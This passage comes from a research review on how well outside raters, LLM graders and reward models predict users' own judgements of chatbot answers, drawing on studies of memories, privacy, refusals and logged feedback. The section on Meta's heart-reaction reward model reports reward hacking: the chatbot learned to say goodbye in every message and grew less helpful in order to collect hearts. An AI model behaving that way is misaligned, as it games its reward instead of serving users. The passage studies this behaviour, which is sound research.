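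The missing effect may also explain why the crowd workers' averages had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with users' averages, despite a Pearson correlation of 0.97. The reported p-value of 0.11 for the rank correlation implies about eight data points, presumably one for each of the four chatbots in positive situations and one for each in negative situations. Raters who cannot tell the two kinds of situation apart will put many neighbouring points in the wrong order, which lowers the rank correlation.

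Svikhnushina and Pu also had GPT-4 rate the dialogues, using instructions they had developed earlier to approximate users' ratings. GPT-4's ratings matched users' ratings better than the crowd workers' did, with a correlation of 0.59 on single dialogues compared with 0.32. On the averages, the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's ratings and users' was 0.99 and the rank correlation was 0.83.

### Raters who put themselves in the user's place

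*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* asked outside raters to imagine being the user. Users talked to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 about either an emotional experience of their own or an assigned topic, such as the piano, and then scored how much they liked the conversation. Three outside raters scored 96 of the conversations, and the researchers averaged their scores.

For the emotional conversations, the outsiders' liking scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the users', which is not significantly different from zero. For the assigned topics, the correlation was 0.35. These estimates are rough because there were only about 50 conversations of each kind. Their approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.14 to 0.40 and 0.07 to 0.58. A lower correlation for the emotional conversations is expected, since a user's own experience involves more that an outsider can't see, but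 the difference could easily be due to chance.

One user mentioned a big move coming up in two weeks, and the model replied that this was exciting and asked how the user felt. The user gave the conversation 1 out of 5 for liking and 5 for consistency, while outside raters gave it an average of 3.67 for liking. Nothing in the opening messages suggests why the user disliked it so much.

The study was mainly about whether people prefer a model that writes as they do. Users who felt the model's style resembled their own liked the conversation more, with correlations of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for assigned topics. The outsiders' similarity scores hardly predicted users' liking (−0.19 and 0.19). In one conversation about taxes, the user began formally and the model replied with remarks like "cutting it close, huh?". The user rated the similarity 2, while the outsiders rated it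 4, 4 and 5. The researchers suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the model, while the outsiders noticed that the two styles ended up alike.

The users' scores suggest that matching a user's style has a large effect on how much the user likes the conversation, though users who liked a conversation may also have been more inclined to say the model wrote like them. A developer using only the outsiders' scores would conclude that the effect is small.

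Outsiders also misread emotions that would affect a user's satisfaction. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer service conversations labelled their own emotions, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages. Annotators sometimes chose "neutral" when participants had reported annoyance, and tended to see gratitude when they had reported relief. Participants occasionally indicated that none of the available labels fitted what they felt, which annotators never did. *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) compared participants' and outside annotators' impressions in a collection of multimodal dialogues and also found significant differences in perception, according to Svikhnushina and Pu.

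The difficulty also arises outside conversations. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to submit 729 of their own social media posts and label the emotions in them, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six outside annotators and five language models then labelled each post. Agreement (kappa) between the writers' labels and the majority label of either the annotators or the models ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

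The models did better than people on most emotions because they found more of the emotions the authors had reported. Averaged over the emotions, the models identified 50% of the authors' labels. Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author identified 29%, and annotators who differed on at least two of these identified 24%. In all three groups, only 36% to 38% of the labels chosen matched the author's. Shared background helped a little, but annotators who had only the post still missed most of what the authors reported. A conversation gives an outsider more evidence than a post does, so these figures shouldn't be read as estimates for conversations.

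### How much of the gap is noise

Outside raters' scores can correlate poorly with users' scores because the raters misunderstand users or because they are inconsistent. The reliability formula can roughly separate these causes. If three raters' scores correlate with one another at a, the reliability of their average is 3a / (1 + 2a). Dividing the observed correlation between that average and users' scores by the square root of the reliability estimates what the correlation would be with a very large number of similar raters.

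| What people scored | Correlation with users | Agreement among raters | Estimated correlation with unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, single responses | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Alexa, interaction so far | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Role-played chats with four chatbots | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Chats about the user's own experience | 0.14 | below 0.25 | 0.20 or more |
| Chats about an assigned topic | 0.35 | below 0.25 | 0.49 or more |

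These estimates assume that each correlation with users is for the average of three raters, and they treat alpha as the correlation between two raters. They correct for the noise in raters' scores but not for the noise in users' scores, so the correlation with users' stable opinions could be even higher.

In the Alexa study, the correction removes about a third of the drop from scores of single responses to scores of the interaction so far. The rest could be because annotators and users judge different things, or because users are less consistent when they give running scores.

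The correction makes a greater difference for the role-played chats, where it nearly doubles the correlation to an estimated 0.62. That is close to the 0.59 that GPT-4 achieved on the same dialogues, so GPT-4's advantage may come mostly from applying the instructions consistently, not from understanding users better than the crowd did as a group. Researchers could get much of the same benefit by hiring more people, but the correlation would rise slowly. By the same formula, 20 crowd workers per dialogue would bring it to about 0.52, at nearly seven times the cost of three.

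More raters would help least with the conversations about users' own experiences. Even if agreement among those raters was as low as 0.1, the estimate would be only 0.28. Much of what determined these users' scores was probably absent from the transcript, or the users scored inconsistently.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement between raters varies with the question they are asked. They recruited 124 crowd workers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and to answer questions about them as the person seeking a film would. Removing careless workers left 1,053 annotations, about five per conversation. Each annotation scored 18 qualities, including accuracy, trust, rapport and overall satisfaction.

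A single rater's reliability was 0.30 for accuracy and for satisfaction, and only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised reliability to 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. Reaching 0.75, which the researchers treat as the threshold for good reliability, would take an estimated 7 raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. Few chatbot evaluations use that many raters per conversation.

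Müller and colleagues also report a second measure of reliability, which was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute the zeros to some workers being consistently harsher than others. That explanation is doubtful, because workers received conversations at random and differences in harshness should have lowered both measures by similar amounts. The zeros may instead come from a problem fitting the statistical model. The first measure is more believable because alpha gave similar figures.

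### The halo effect

Many of Müller and colleagues' 18 scores overlapped. Workers who thought a recommender was accurate also tended to find it useful, easy to use and transparent. Satisfaction, trust, willingness to use the system and willingness to buy what it recommended were even more closely linked. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences every score. Five qualities, including rapport, humanness and novelty, were less closely tied to the overall impression. Raters agreed least on rapport and humanness.

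If a rater dislikes a recommender and marks it down for accuracy, attentiveness and trust together, a developer can't tell from the scores why users disliked the conversation or which of these to fix. Müller and colleagues recommend asking several raters a few questions, such as how satisfying and useful the conversation was, instead of asking one rater many. The same effect may explain part of the strong link between relevance and overall quality in Finch and Choi's study, because one expert scored both.

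Even a perfect rater's scores for different qualities would correlate, because a recommender that understands a request will usually make more accurate and more useful suggestions. Müller and colleagues had no scores from the film seekers who had the conversations, so they could measure how far raters agreed with one another but not whether the raters were right. They also couldn't check whether the seekers would have distinguished between the 18 qualities any better.

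Users may not separate their overall liking for a conversation from its specific qualities much either. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, users' liking for a conversation correlated at 0.74 with how empathetic they found the model in emotional conversations, and at 0.80 with how engaging they found it in the others. The correlations with consistency were weaker, at 0.44 and 0.50, because many users found a conversation perfectly consistent and still disliked it.

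## Automated graders tested against participants' own judgements

GPT-4 matched users' ratings of four empathetic chatbots better than crowd workers did, and it matched searchers' preferences at Bing slightly better than Bing's own employees did. Automated graders look less dependable in four user studies from 2025 and 2026, which covered personalised research reports, answers based on stored memories, private information and refusals. The verdicts on privacy and refusals are weaker evidence about what users prefer, because those participants worked from situations that researchers gave them, whereas participants in the other two studies had asked the questions themselves.

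### Research reports tailored to the reader

"Deep research" tools search for papers on a question and write a long report with citations. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built one that tailors its reports to each researcher. It infers a profile of the researcher from papers they pick. When they ask a question, it proposes changes to the report, such as an extra section on metrics, and makes the ones they accept.

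The team hired 21 computer science researchers who already used such tools. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own to a 90-minute interview. They said whether they were satisfied with each statement in their profile, each proposed change and the way the report carried out each change. Of these 1,044 verdicts, 73% were favourable. The complaints included nine common kinds, none of which the team had found when it earlier checked the tool on simulated users with an automated grader. For example, 44% of complaints about proposed changes were that the change was too narrow, and 38% of complaints about reports were that the content was too vague.

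Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four language models could predict the participants' verdicts. The models received the same material as the participants, including the papers, the proposed changes and the coloured highlights showing where the report had been tailored. They also received a definition of the relevant kind of complaint and six worked examples.

For each output that a participant disliked, the test set included two that the same participant liked. One was chosen at random, and the other was the closest in style to the disliked output. A program that always guessed "liked" would therefore be right 67% of the time. No model did significantly better than that on any kind of complaint.

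Without this baseline, a grader that was right 65% of the time might seem useful. The liked and disliked outputs came from the same person, so a grader could not score well by working out which participants were hard to please. The team also matched the outputs on style, which made it harder for a grader to rely on how they were written.

However, a grader that fails to beat this baseline can still have a kappa above zero and help a developer find complaints. The samples were also small, with about 280 unfavourable verdicts spread over nine or more kinds of complaint, or roughly 30 per kind at most on average. With samples this small, a grader would need to be right about 80% of the time to beat 67% convincingly, so the experiment rules out very good graders but not mildly useful ones.

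Giving the models fewer examples did not help, and neither did removing the definitions. The information the models received probably contained no sign of some complaints. For example, participants rejected some profile statements that were true but unimportant to them, and they rejected some proposed changes because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out.

Few researchers test automated graders against participants' own judgements. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference on language processing. More than half used automated graders, but only ten tested whether the graders were reliable, and only two included a study with real users.

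### Answers that draw on stored memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that use memories, which are facts an assistant stores from earlier conversations. The 87 participants supplied recent questions from their ChatGPT histories, a profile drawn from those histories, and a list of things they had done in the past month. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with access to nine of the participant's memories and one without. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive. They saw only pairs that differed substantially because of the memories, so the results may not hold for answers that use memories more lightly.

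One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer with memories suggested starting at noon, when this person is usually most productive. The participant rated the other answer "much better" and gave no reason. An outside rater could easily have counted the noon start as a strength.

The researchers tested two graders on the 291 pairs where the participant had called one answer much better. Participants preferred the answer with memories in 45.0% of these pairs, so always choosing the other answer would be right 55.0% of the time. The graders were GPT-5.2, which received the question, the memories and both answers, and Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model that scores one answer at a time. The kappas in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

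| Grader | Matched the participant | Chose the answer with memories | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the answer without memories | 55.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Skywork, given the memories | 52.9% | 81.1% | 0.11 |
| Skywork, not given the memories | 58.8% | 19.6% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.1% | 67.2% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 with rubric criteria | 59.6% | – | – |
| Criteria weighted by participants' choices | 72.8% | – | – |

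With 291 pairs, each accuracy could be off by about six percentage points in either direction by chance. Only the accuracy in the last row is clearly above 55.0%.

Giving Skywork the memories quadrupled how often it chose the personalised answer, but its kappa stayed about the same, so it got no better at telling when a participant wanted one. GPT-5.2 had a similar but weaker bias towards personalised answers.

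The rubric criteria rewarded relevant use of memories and penalised unsupported assumptions about the person. Giving them to GPT-5.2 raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, or about four pairs, which could easily be chance.

Training on participants' choices helped much more. A language model read batches of choices and proposed criteria that might explain them, which the researchers merged into a list of about 12. These included an answer's length, its number of headings, and how well the available memories justified its personal assumptions. A regression on participants' choices then set the weight of each criterion. The researchers tested the result only on people whose choices were not used in training.

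Headings and length received the two largest weights, followed by the relevance of the memories. Alone, the criteria unrelated to memory reached 67.0% and the memory criteria reached 62.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning what kind of answer people like in general.

Part of it may also have come from differences between the models that wrote the answers. Participants preferred the answer without memories in 96 of Gemini's 136 pairs, but the one with memories in 34 of Claude's 45. Based on the reported percentages, a rule that considered only which model wrote the pair would have been right 64% of the time, more often than any off-the-shelf grader in the table. The trained weights were about eight points more accurate than this rule, compared with 18 points more accurate than always choosing the answer without memories.

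### Situations supplied by researchers

*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) had 94 people in the United States judge responses to 90 scenarios. In each scenario, an assistant had to complete a task, such as replying to an email, using material that contained private information. GPT-5 wrote the responses. Each participant judged five scenarios, and at least five participants judged each scenario. They answered seven questions, including whether the response was helpful, whether it respected privacy norms and whether it respected their personal privacy preferences. Five language models, including GPT-5, completed the same survey five times each.

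Participants judged the response helpful 87% of the time. But they often disagreed about the same response, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.36. One response included a temporary password in an email. Two participants accepted this, while others said nobody should send passwords that way. On the question about privacy norms, participants gave answers at opposite ends of the scale in 30% of scenarios.

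The five graders had an alpha of 0.78 with one another, and each had an alpha of at least 0.88 across its own repeated answers. Yet their correlations with participants' average ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.68, depending on the grader and the question. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero, so the graders did track participants' ratings to some degree.

These participants' own private emails were not at stake, so the correlations show how well graders predict a group's average impression of someone else's situation. Predicting one user's opinion could be harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025) compared how 13 models and 677 people judged the privacy of texts. It reached a more optimistic conclusion about automated graders, but warned that a general notion of privacy can differ greatly from individual opinions.

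For refusals, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared styles of response instead of single conversations. They gave 480 people in the United States requests to make and a motive for each. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to fill a light-hearted book or to find material for offending people. Participants then rated a response that GPT-4o had written in advance in one of five styles:

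- full compliance
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and never says that it is refusing
- redirection to a safer topic
- refusal with an explanation
- direct refusal

Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial compliance came second, lowering ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. Redirection and explanation ranked between partial compliance and direct refusal.

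Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five styles. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals, and several reward models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. The paper is not entirely consistent on this point, because it also reports that most of the reward models favoured full and partial compliance for innocent-looking requests with a harmless motive.

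This mismatch does not show that the reward models were wrong. Participants liked full compliance even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive, and a developer has good reason not to train for that preference. The ranking of the four refusal styles is more useful evidence, since all four withhold the harmful details. But partial compliance is deliberately vague, and some participants may have liked it because they did not notice that the assistant had refused. The researchers also could not check how well participants kept to the roles they were playing.

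### Why agreement among graders proves little

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) also found that automated graders agreed with one another more than people did. Three annotators and five language models judged 3,969 pairs of user facts and new requests, deciding whether the fact, such as being a Java developer, should affect the answer. Kappa averaged 0.43 between annotators and 0.60 between models, but only 0.30 between annotators and models. The annotators were outsiders, so their judgements don't show which facts the users would have wanted an assistant to consider.

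Much of the disagreement arose because the models marked 40% to 60% of facts as relevant, while annotators marked about 20%. If a person marks 20% and a model marks 50%, kappa cannot exceed 0.40, even if the model marks every fact that the person chose. The models marked most of the facts that a majority of annotators had chosen, but they also marked many others.

Automated graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, as one of Wu and colleagues' scenarios shows. A character called Emily asks for job-hunting tips, but the reply the assistant writes discusses someone else's upcoming interview and gives her none. Four of the five participants noticed this. All five graders rated the reply as helpful in all 25 runs, with explanations that it "directly addresses" the task.

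Graders can agree because they are all accurate or because they all make the same mistakes. Suppose 36% of the variation in each grader's scores follows people's stable opinions, 42% comes from a bias that all the graders share, and the rest is random. Any two graders then have a correlation of 0.36 + 0.42 = 0.78. But each grader's correlation with people's opinions is only √0.36, or 0.60, because the shared bias is unrelated to those opinions. If the shared bias made up the whole 78%, the graders would agree just as well, but their scores would have no correlation with people's opinions.

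Adding more graders of the same kind helps little, because averaging doesn't remove the bias they share. In this example, the average of any number of graders would correlate with people's opinions at 0.68 at most, which is √(0.36 / 0.78). When Wu and colleagues averaged all 25 answers per scenario, the correlations with participants' judgements were still weak to moderate.

A single grader's consistency also doesn't show that it tracks participants' judgements. Qwen-3, one of Wu and colleagues' graders, answered "agree" for every scenario when asked whether the response respected personal privacy preferences, so its answers were perfectly consistent but could not distinguish a careful response from a careless one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 made the same choice in 78% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, but only 60% of those stable choices matched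 the participant's. Its average reported confidence was almost as high when it was wrong (74 out of 100) as when it was right (77).

Shared biases may come partly from how language models write. Zhang and colleagues found that the more often a model mentioned facts about the user in its own answers, with phrases like "given your interest in machine learning", the higher it tended to score answers that did the same. The correlation was 0.90, but across only five models. The annotators were almost indifferent to such phrases. Developers also train many models on similar text, which probably gives them some of the same habits.

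Graders do not always agree with one another. When requests were openly harmful, two of Zheng and colleagues' reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while others ranked it lower. Wu and colleagues' five graders had an overall alpha of 0.78, but on questions about personal privacy preferences their answers were three points apart on the five-point scale for every scenario.

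People can disagree without any of them judging badly. In another of Wu and colleagues' scenarios, the assistant drafted a message asking a childcare support network for advice and included the children's names. Three participants said this violated their privacy preferences and two found it acceptable. All five could have been right about their own preferences, and no single score from a grader could match them all.

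### Do noisy ratings explain the low scores?

Participants' ratings might be too inconsistent for any automated grader to match well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers the best test of this, because ten participants judged some pairs again three days later. They again preferred 34 (73.9%) of the 46 answers they had first called much better.

The researchers compare the 72.8% accuracy of their trained weights with how often people agreed with their own earlier choices, as if little room for improvement remained. But that rate, like agreement between raters, can be lower than the highest accuracy a grader could reach. If all the choices were equally unreliable, each would match the person's stable preference about 85% of the time, so a perfect grader would be about 85% accurate. If some choices were firm and the rest were random, the ceiling would be 74%. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 58%, well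 below both ceilings.

The 73.9% figure is imprecise because it rests on 46 choices, and the true consistency could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. If it is near 60%, noise could explain most of the graders' failure. The trained weights are better evidence against this explanation. Although they were fitted to other people's choices, they matched 73% of the same 291 choices, so noise cannot be the main reason that GPT-5.2 matched only 58%.

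Noise could explain more of the results on privacy. By the reliability formula, an alpha of 0.36 among individual participants gives the average of five a reliability of about 0.74, which caps a grader's correlation with that average at about 0.86. Correcting for noise raises the correlations from 0.24–0.68 to about 0.28–0.79, so the best result looks fairly good but the worst is still poor. But Wu and colleagues calculated a single alpha for the whole survey. The participants' averages may have been much less reliable on questions where nearly every response got a favourable answer, so noise could account for more of the lowest correlations.

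Training on human ratings does not always help as it did for memories. Zhang and colleagues also had their annotators compare personalised answers with generic ones, and trained reward models on these ratings. The reward models correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3, no better than the strongest off-the-shelf graders, which reached about 0.37. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.33, so by the same formula the ceiling was between 0.57 for a single annotator's ratings and 0.77 for the average of three. The reward models were well below even the lower figure. With only 1,101 ratings, they may have had too little to learn from. The annotators were also guessing what would suit strangers, whereas the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were choosing for themselves.

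Noise is hardest to assess for the personalised research reports, because Balepur and colleagues' participants did not rate anything twice. They explained their reasons aloud as they went, so it is unlikely that most of their verdicts were arbitrary, but this does not show how many they would have repeated a few days later.

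## Feedback and votes from people using deployed assistants

The user studies in the last section recruited people and asked them to judge the answers. Companies that run assistants have records of far more conversations, with people who wanted the answers for their own purposes. But very few of these users say whether an answer was good, so researchers rely on rare clicks on feedback buttons, infer satisfaction from behaviour, or interrupt people to ask for a vote.

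### What logs record

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the technology company Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, studied the logs of a popular Chinese assistant. The users had joined a programme that let the company use their conversations for research. The team counted how often six signs of dissatisfaction appeared in 40,000 sessions.

| Sign | Times found |
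|---|---|
| The user repeated the question | 10,337 |
| The user reworded the question | 4,773 |
| The user moved on too fast to have read the answer ("skimming") | 756 |
| The user complained | 199 |
| The user dismissed the answer | 187 |
| The user pressed the dislike button | 65 |

Dislikes make up 0.4% of the total. The team inferred the rest. They used fixed word patterns to find complaints and dismissals, and looked for similar wording to find repeated and reworded questions. A language model then checked the matches.

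The rule for skimming flags an answer if the user's next message arrives within 30 seconds and also within 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, which corresponds to reading 400 characters a minute. A 100-character answer is flagged if the user replies within 15 seconds. Above 200 characters, only the 30-second limit matters. Answers in the researchers' test set averaged about 750 to 840 characters, so the rule flags a typical answer whenever the user replies within 30 seconds.

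A quick reply doesn't always mean dissatisfaction. If the tenant from the opening example glanced at her letter and typed "shorter, please", the rule would rightly flag the answer. But it would also flag the answer if she liked the letter and immediately asked for a similar one to her plumber, although the language model's check might catch the mistake. The team set the time limits by studying cases where people skimmed an answer and then explicitly disliked it, so the rule may fit people who press the dislike button better than people who don't.

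Repeated questions are by far the most common sign, so mistakes about them would matter most. A user may repeat a question because the answer was bad, or because they want a second version of something they liked.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, raise similar problems with logs at the Chinese company Alibaba. For example, a long session can mean that the user was absorbed or confused. To address this, they had experts score 700 sessions from 1 to 5 and trained a small program to predict the scores from a language model's internal activity. Its predictions had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 with the experts' scores. The paper calls this "human alignment", but the experts were outside raters applying a rubric that a language model had drafted.

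### Finding the answers that users disliked

Hong and colleagues used their labels to test automated graders. They assembled 1,000 answers with signs of satisfaction and 1,000 with signs of dissatisfaction. They then had each of 26 language models predict whether the user was satisfied, given the conversation up to and including the answer. The team also trained its own model on about 17,000 other answers that users had explicitly liked or disliked.

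| Grader | Good answers recognised | Bad answers recognised | Overall accuracy | Estimated accuracy with a balanced cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 21.2% | 59.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.8% | 50.1% | 72.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 65.1% | 75.0% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% | 78% |
| Model trained on feedback | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% | 78% |

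All 26 models overpredicted user satisfaction. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall accuracy but still missed more than a third of the bad answers, and DeepSeek V3 missed nearly nine in ten.

The last column estimates how much of this is due to leniency. The estimate treats a grader as if it scored each answer's quality and called the answer bad when the score fell below a cutoff. If the scores for good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the first two columns determine how far apart the curves are. That distance determines how accurate the grader would be with a cutoff halfway between them.

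On this estimate, most of the graders in the table distinguish good answers from bad about equally well, and their overall accuracy differs mainly because some are more lenient. The figure for DeepSeek V3 is uncertain because it depends on only three good answers that the model misjudged. Hong and colleagues conclude that models can learn to predict user feedback, but their training may mainly have taught the model how often to predict dissatisfaction, since GPT-5.1 distinguishes good answers from bad at least as well without it.

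The even split between good and bad answers also makes leniency look worse than it would in practice. If only one answer in ten were bad, 39% of the answers Claude Opus 4.7 flagged would be bad, compared with 31% for the trained model. Kappa would be about 0.40 for Claude and 0.34 for the trained model. The trained model would still find more bad answers, which may matter more to a developer with time to check false alarms.

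Hong and colleagues also tested whether graders do better with a finer scale or a rubric. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 recognised 56% to 65% of bad answers when they gave a verdict of satisfied or dissatisfied. They recognised 43% to 59% when they scored answers on scales of four to seven points, and 20% to 42% when they used rubrics from three existing benchmarks. Adding a "neutral" option also lowered accuracy, because many models chose it for bad answers that were hard for them to judge.

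The drop with rubrics is large, plausibly because an answer can meet most of a rubric's criteria and still annoy the user by being twice as long as they wanted. However, the share of bad answers that a grader recognises also depends on which scores count as bad. A cutoff one point higher would have caught more bad answers but also wrongly flagged more good ones. The lower figures therefore don't prove that scales and rubrics contain less information about what users liked.

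Changing the grader's instructions had modest effects. Asking it to work out what sort of person the user was before giving a verdict raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across five models. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently.

### Doubts about the labels

Language models helped choose the test cases, which probably made the test easier. One model proposed examples of failed answers. Another scored each example from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how credible and severe the failure was, and the team kept examples that averaged at least 4 with no score below 3. If a user disliked an answer for a reason that the transcript did not reveal, the models probably would not have identified a credible failure, and the case would have been left out. If so, graders would do worse on a random sample of disliked answers than they did on this test.

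The labels are also partly guesses. Hong and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 bad answers had an explicit dislike and how many had only an inferred sign. At the rate in the table of signs, 70,000 ordinary sessions would contain only about 114 dislikes. Unless the team sought out sessions with dislikes, most of the "bad" labels must have been inferred from users' behaviour.

Three outside experts, each with over three years' experience in customer service call centres, tried to predict the labels. Each judged 50 answers, half of them good, and matched the labels on 68%, 74% and 66% of them. With so few cases, each figure could be off by about 13 points. The experts recognised 72% to 76% of the bad answers, which implies 56% to 76% of the good ones. So they were harsher than the models, as Finch and Choi's expert was harsher than the users of a social chatbot.

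Some of the difference between the experts and the labels will come from mistakes in the labels, since a user who repeats a question may have been happy with the answer. Researchers can't separate these mistakes from real disagreement between experts and users without asking the users.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta used a less ambiguous signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one message in a thousand receives one.

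The team chose hearts because they were linked to whether new users came back. When the share of a user's first-day messages that received a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and someone who already likes chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

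The team built a reward model in three steps:

1. They collected a million messages from the chatbot, 100,000 of which had a heart. Each came with up to ten turns of the conversation before it.
2. They took a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and replaced the part that produces text with one that produces a single probability.
3. They trained it to predict whether each message had received a heart.

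The team treated messages without a heart as negative examples, even though many users who like an answer don't react to it. They then tested the reward model on 5,000 later conversations. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

Hearts are so rare that it is still not good at picking out the individual messages that received one. If the scores of messages with and without hearts follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half of the messages with hearts would also catch about 7% of those without. Fewer than one in a hundred of the messages above the cutoff would have a heart, though many of the others above it may have pleased their users just as much.

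The reward model was much better at comparing whole versions of the chatbot. The team had ten versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from live users in *A/B tests*, in which a company gives different versions to randomly chosen users. With ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is strong even at the lower end. None of these versions had been trained directly to win hearts.

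Han and colleagues then trained two versions for hearts as well as helpfulness and safety. Hearts had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in the other, while helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
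| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is less certain than its reported p-value of 0.03 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may have given several hearts.

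The reward model still predicted the direction of change after the team had trained the chatbot against it. To get hearts, however, the chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the more heavily trained version said goodbye in every message. In one example, the chatbot replied to a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting.

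People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot therefore learned to end conversations, an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. If goodbyes kept attracting hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

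The helpfulness score that fell comes from another reward model, trained on the choices of expert annotators. The fall shows that answers which won more hearts from users did worse by a standard based on outside raters, not that users found them less helpful. Neither standard covers everything. The heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the team recommends using it only alongside checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Thumbs-up buttons have a related weakness, because users may reward flattery.

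### Choosing between two answers

A heart or a dislike records a reaction to one answer, but developers often want to know which of two answers a user would prefer. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 800 pairs of answers from the logs of a Chinese assistant. For some pairs, the assistant had shown the user both answers and asked them to choose. For others, the user had asked for a new answer, and the team assumed that the new one was better.

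| Judge | Chose the user's preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Model trained on likes and dislikes of single answers | 52.8% |
| 18 language models with instructions only | 55.1% to 65.3% |
| Model trained to compare an answer with its replacement | 76.9% |
| Ten outside annotators, on average | 82.7% |

The model trained on likes and dislikes scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and with 800 pairs the difference could be chance. It was similar in design to the trained model in *UXBench*, which recognised liked and disliked answers better than any off-the-shelf model. A model may learn which requests and users tend to produce dislikes without learning which answer to a given request is better.

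Meta's researchers had found a more encouraging result in a small experiment. They took a public set of paired answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad according to whether an annotator had preferred it. A model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs. But those labels depended only on how an answer compared with its partner, whereas whether someone presses a real like button also depends on their mood, habits and what they asked for.

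The annotators' 82.7% is much higher than most of the rates of agreement between users and outsiders described so far, probably partly because of how the pairs were selected. Human reviewers checked the pairs, and the team sorted them by the reason one answer was better, such as matching the user's preferred style or recognising an unstated need. Pairs were less likely to be included if no outsider could see why one answer was better.

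The assumption about replaced answers is also doubtful, because a user who asks for a new answer has seen only the first one and may later prefer it to the new one. The best model learned from the same kind of data, so it may partly have learned to recognise second attempts.

The team also gave judges a short profile of the user, covering seven facts such as age group, region and how often the person left feedback. On the 200 pairs whose answers differed in how well they suited the user's style, accuracy rose by 10.7 points on average, and all 19 automated judges improved. On the other 600 pairs, the profile made little difference on average.

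### Personal rankings and the overall ranking

Arena combines its users' votes into one ranking of models, but someone choosing a model may care more about whether the ranking matches their own preferences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined this with votes that Arena published in 2023, when it was called Chatbot Arena. Of 13,383 users, 115 had voted at least 25 times. The paper ranked the 20 models separately for each of these users and compared each personal ranking with the overall one.

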